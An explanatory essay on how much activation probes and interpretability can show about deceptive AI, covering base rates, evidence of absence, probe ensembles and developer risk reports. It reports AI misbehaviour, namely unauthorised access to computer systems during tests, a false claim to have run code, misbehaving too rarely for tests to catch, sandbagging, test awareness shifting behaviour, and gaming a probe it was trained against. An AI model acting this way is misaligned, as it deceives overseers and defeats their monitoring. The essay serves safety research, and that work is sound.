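The reviewer can also be another model. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Instead of a probe, the search used a scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic. With about 2.3 million flags per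 incident, the scan would have been useless as an alarm, but it cut the number of transcripts to review by 98%.

A probe can also support a finding reached by other means. At 1% false alarms, the probe with d = 3 is 75 times as likely to flag a deceptive conversation as an honest one, so a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 75. If other evidence has already put the probability of deception at 50%, the flag raises it to 99%. For a conversation drawn at random from the million, the flag raises the probability only to 0.7%. This calculation assumes that the probe's errors are independent of the other evidence. If certain words made a reader suspicious and the probe responds to the same words, the flag adds little.

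### Acting on a single conversation

Blocking a user or shutting down an agent because of one reading requires much more. If p is the probability of deception, acting is worthwhile when

p > cost of a wrong intervention / (cost of a wrong intervention + cost of a miss)

For an average alarm from the probe with d = 3 to justify intervening, missing a deception would have to be about 133 times as bad as a wrong intervention. That may be true if the intervention is a short delay while another model checks the response, but it is unlikely if the intervention closes somebody's account.

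Alarms with very high scores deserve more trust than average ones. With bell curves of equal width, a score x standard deviations above the honest centre multiplies the odds of deception by exp(dx − d²/2). When one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive and d = 3, deception is more likely than not only if the score is above 4.57. Only about 6 of the 100 deceptive conversations score that high. This estimate also depends on the extreme tail of the honest scores, where the bell curve is least reliable.

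### Why a silent probe is weak evidence of absence

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. She runs a test that would reveal such a goal 75% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. The test finds nothing. The odds of a hidden goal fall by a factor of about four, and the probability drops from 20% to 6%, which is useful but far from enough to rule one out.

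The 75% also comes from examples of deception that researchers already had. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, detectors that worked well on lies the models had been instructed to tell did much worse on lies they had learned in training. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that her probe cannot detect the kind of hidden goal this model might have. The probability that the model has such a goal then cannot fall below 11%, however many conversations she tests without an alarm, because more tests of the same kind cannot reveal a goal the probe is unable to detect. To get below 11%, she needs a different method or evidence that the probe would have worked here.

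A lack of flags is also no evidence about cases that nobody examined. Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search for relevant tests had missed.

A model might also misbehave so rarely that the behaviour never occurs during testing, in which case a better probe would not help. If it takes a harmful action once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no example, while a million conversations with users will contain about ten. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats this as a strategy a model could choose deliberately, and Anthropic tests whether its models can act at such low rates.

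The same difficulty is central to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. Nanda argues that proving a model isn't deceptive is extremely hard because researchers may always have missed something, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. A commenter suggested running only the 99.9% that researchers understood, much as one replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Another replied that existing explanations cover at most 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models they address. According to a further reply, reconstructions could carry unexplained information in the exact values of the activations.

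A guarantee about worst-case behaviour can bear almost no error. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, a leftover of less than 0.01% in one matrix made the guarantee worthless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. An attacker can try as many jailbreaks as they like. If a probe stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred attempts gets through is 99.4%. The attacker can also learn from each failure, so the real chance may be higher.

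### When defensible choices give different answers

The discussion so far has treated the probe as fixed, but an analyst chose its layer, training data and threshold, and another competent analyst might have chosen differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that supposedly carry out a task. Mahale wanted to find out whether a company could use a circuit in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The study did not test probes, and it covered only one model, GPT-2 Small, on one task, completing a sentence with the right name.

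Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a connection and how to score the result, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components take part. The statements conflicted in 73.2% of pairs. Some conflicts were only about the number of components, but in 57% of pairs the statements were about different layers. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour comes from early layers, followed by late layers at 28%.

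Before the main run, Mahale set three tolerances, requiring 95%, 90% or 80% of the combinations to agree on one statement. Only 41% agreed, so the result met none of them. The choice of scoring metric had the most influence, but requiring everyone to use the same one still left conflicts in 59% of pairs.

The 73% partly reflects differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the layers named in the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the method does better than chance. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and one metric accounted for about half of those that did, so a different mix of combinations could have given a different figure.

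These percentages do not apply to probes, but the procedure could. An auditor could retrain a probe with every defensible layer, penalty and training set, and report how many of the versions give the same verdict. Agreement would not prove the verdict right, since all the versions might make the same error, but disagreement would be a good reason not to act on any one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a similar case from neuroscience, in which research groups analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results.

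### How developers use activation evidence

Anthropic's 2026 publications mostly give activation evidence a supporting role. For Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used texts from a natural language autoencoder to review transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. It looked for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from its written output. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the model apparently decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment.

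That conclusion rests mostly on transcripts that other monitoring had flagged, so the analysis can help explain known misbehaviour but is poorly placed to find misbehaviour that the other monitoring missed. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. Anthropic used no activation evidence to check whether the model had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. It had a model grade 800 transcripts instead.

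In one flagged case, the model reported that its new game-playing program had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. The autoencoder's text described the model as knowing that it had never run the program. The transcript alone proves that the report was false. The activation evidence bears only on whether the model knew this, and it is suggestive but not conclusive. The activation could encode the fact that no run took place without the model treating its own report as a fabrication. Anthropic draws a similar inference in its June card for Mythos 5, using interpretability to argue that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

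Behaviour outside the laboratory's intended limits had more influence on the overall risk rating. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* gives a four-part argument that severe misalignment has probably not gone unnoticed. The first three parts cover earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and the training of the current models. The fourth is the alignment assessment, which includes the activation evidence.

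Activation evidence is more prominent in measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which a transcript scores 6 or more if the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

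Such percentages also contain the judge's errors. If the judge flags a share t of the transcripts that deserve it and a share f of those that don't, then

true share = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

With invented values of 80% for t and 10% for f, a measured share of 43% means a true share of 47%. If f is 30% instead, the true share is 26%. The increase from one model to the next is more trustworthy than either level if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models.

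The forum post's main objection is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. One way to find out is to suppress the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and see what changes. Anthropic inhibited such representations in its earlier assessment of Mythos Preview.

A study from OpenAI suggests why the effect of test awareness on a model's behaviour matters more than the awareness itself. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. They examined the models' behaviour and written reasoning, not their activations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but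 telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. A probe that detected "this is a test" without error would therefore still not show how well the test results predict real use. A probe for the purpose the model attributes to the test might be more informative.

### What counts as adequate evidence

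Nanda thinks imperfect tools are worth using as one layer among several. Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, and suggests that "highly reliable" could mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. But interpretability can add a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods, and it can make deception riskier for the model even if it isn't reliable on its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

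The value of another layer depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the first. If two detectors each have a separation of d and their errors have a correlation of r, the best combination has a separation of

d × √(2 / (1 + r))

Combining two independent detectors that each have d = 3 gives d = 4.24. Together they can catch 75 of the 100 deceptive conversations with about 180 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for one detector alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d is only 3.46, and catching the same 75 raises about 2,600 false alarms. A probe and a model that reads the transcript may well share errors, for instance on fiction.

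Commenters on Nanda's post disagreed about which layers will last. One expected that the models most in need of control could reason in ways people cannot read, which would rule out monitoring their written reasoning. Another pointed out that companies train outputs heavily to look friendly, so internal states might be a more faithful guide in commercial models than in laboratory ones. Both points favour keeping probes as one of the layers. But a probe loses this advantage if developers train the model against it, because the model can then learn to change the probe's reading without changing its behaviour.

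Méloux and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which every interpretability claim needs a comparison with null models, a stated uncertainty and a stated scope. They compare a claim without uncertainty to a clinical trial that reports an effect without a confidence interval. If a probe catches 75 of 100 known lies, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 66% to 82%. That interval covers only sampling error, so the rate may fall outside it for unfamiliar kinds of lies. The standard fits claims of absence and decisions about single cases well. It matters less when a probe ranks cases for review, because reviewers will soon notice if the top cases are worthless.

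A third position is that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness on a task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable proxy task connected to a safety goal, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and using more complex methods only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering worked better than more complicated methods.

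On this view, an unexplained 20% of the variance matters only if it makes the tool worse at its task. That is a sensible way to judge a monitor, but the judgement then depends on which task is chosen. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for. In lie detection, for example, the Goldowsky-Dill probe would have looked useful on instructed lies but was barely better than chance on trained ones, which are closer to what an auditor fears.
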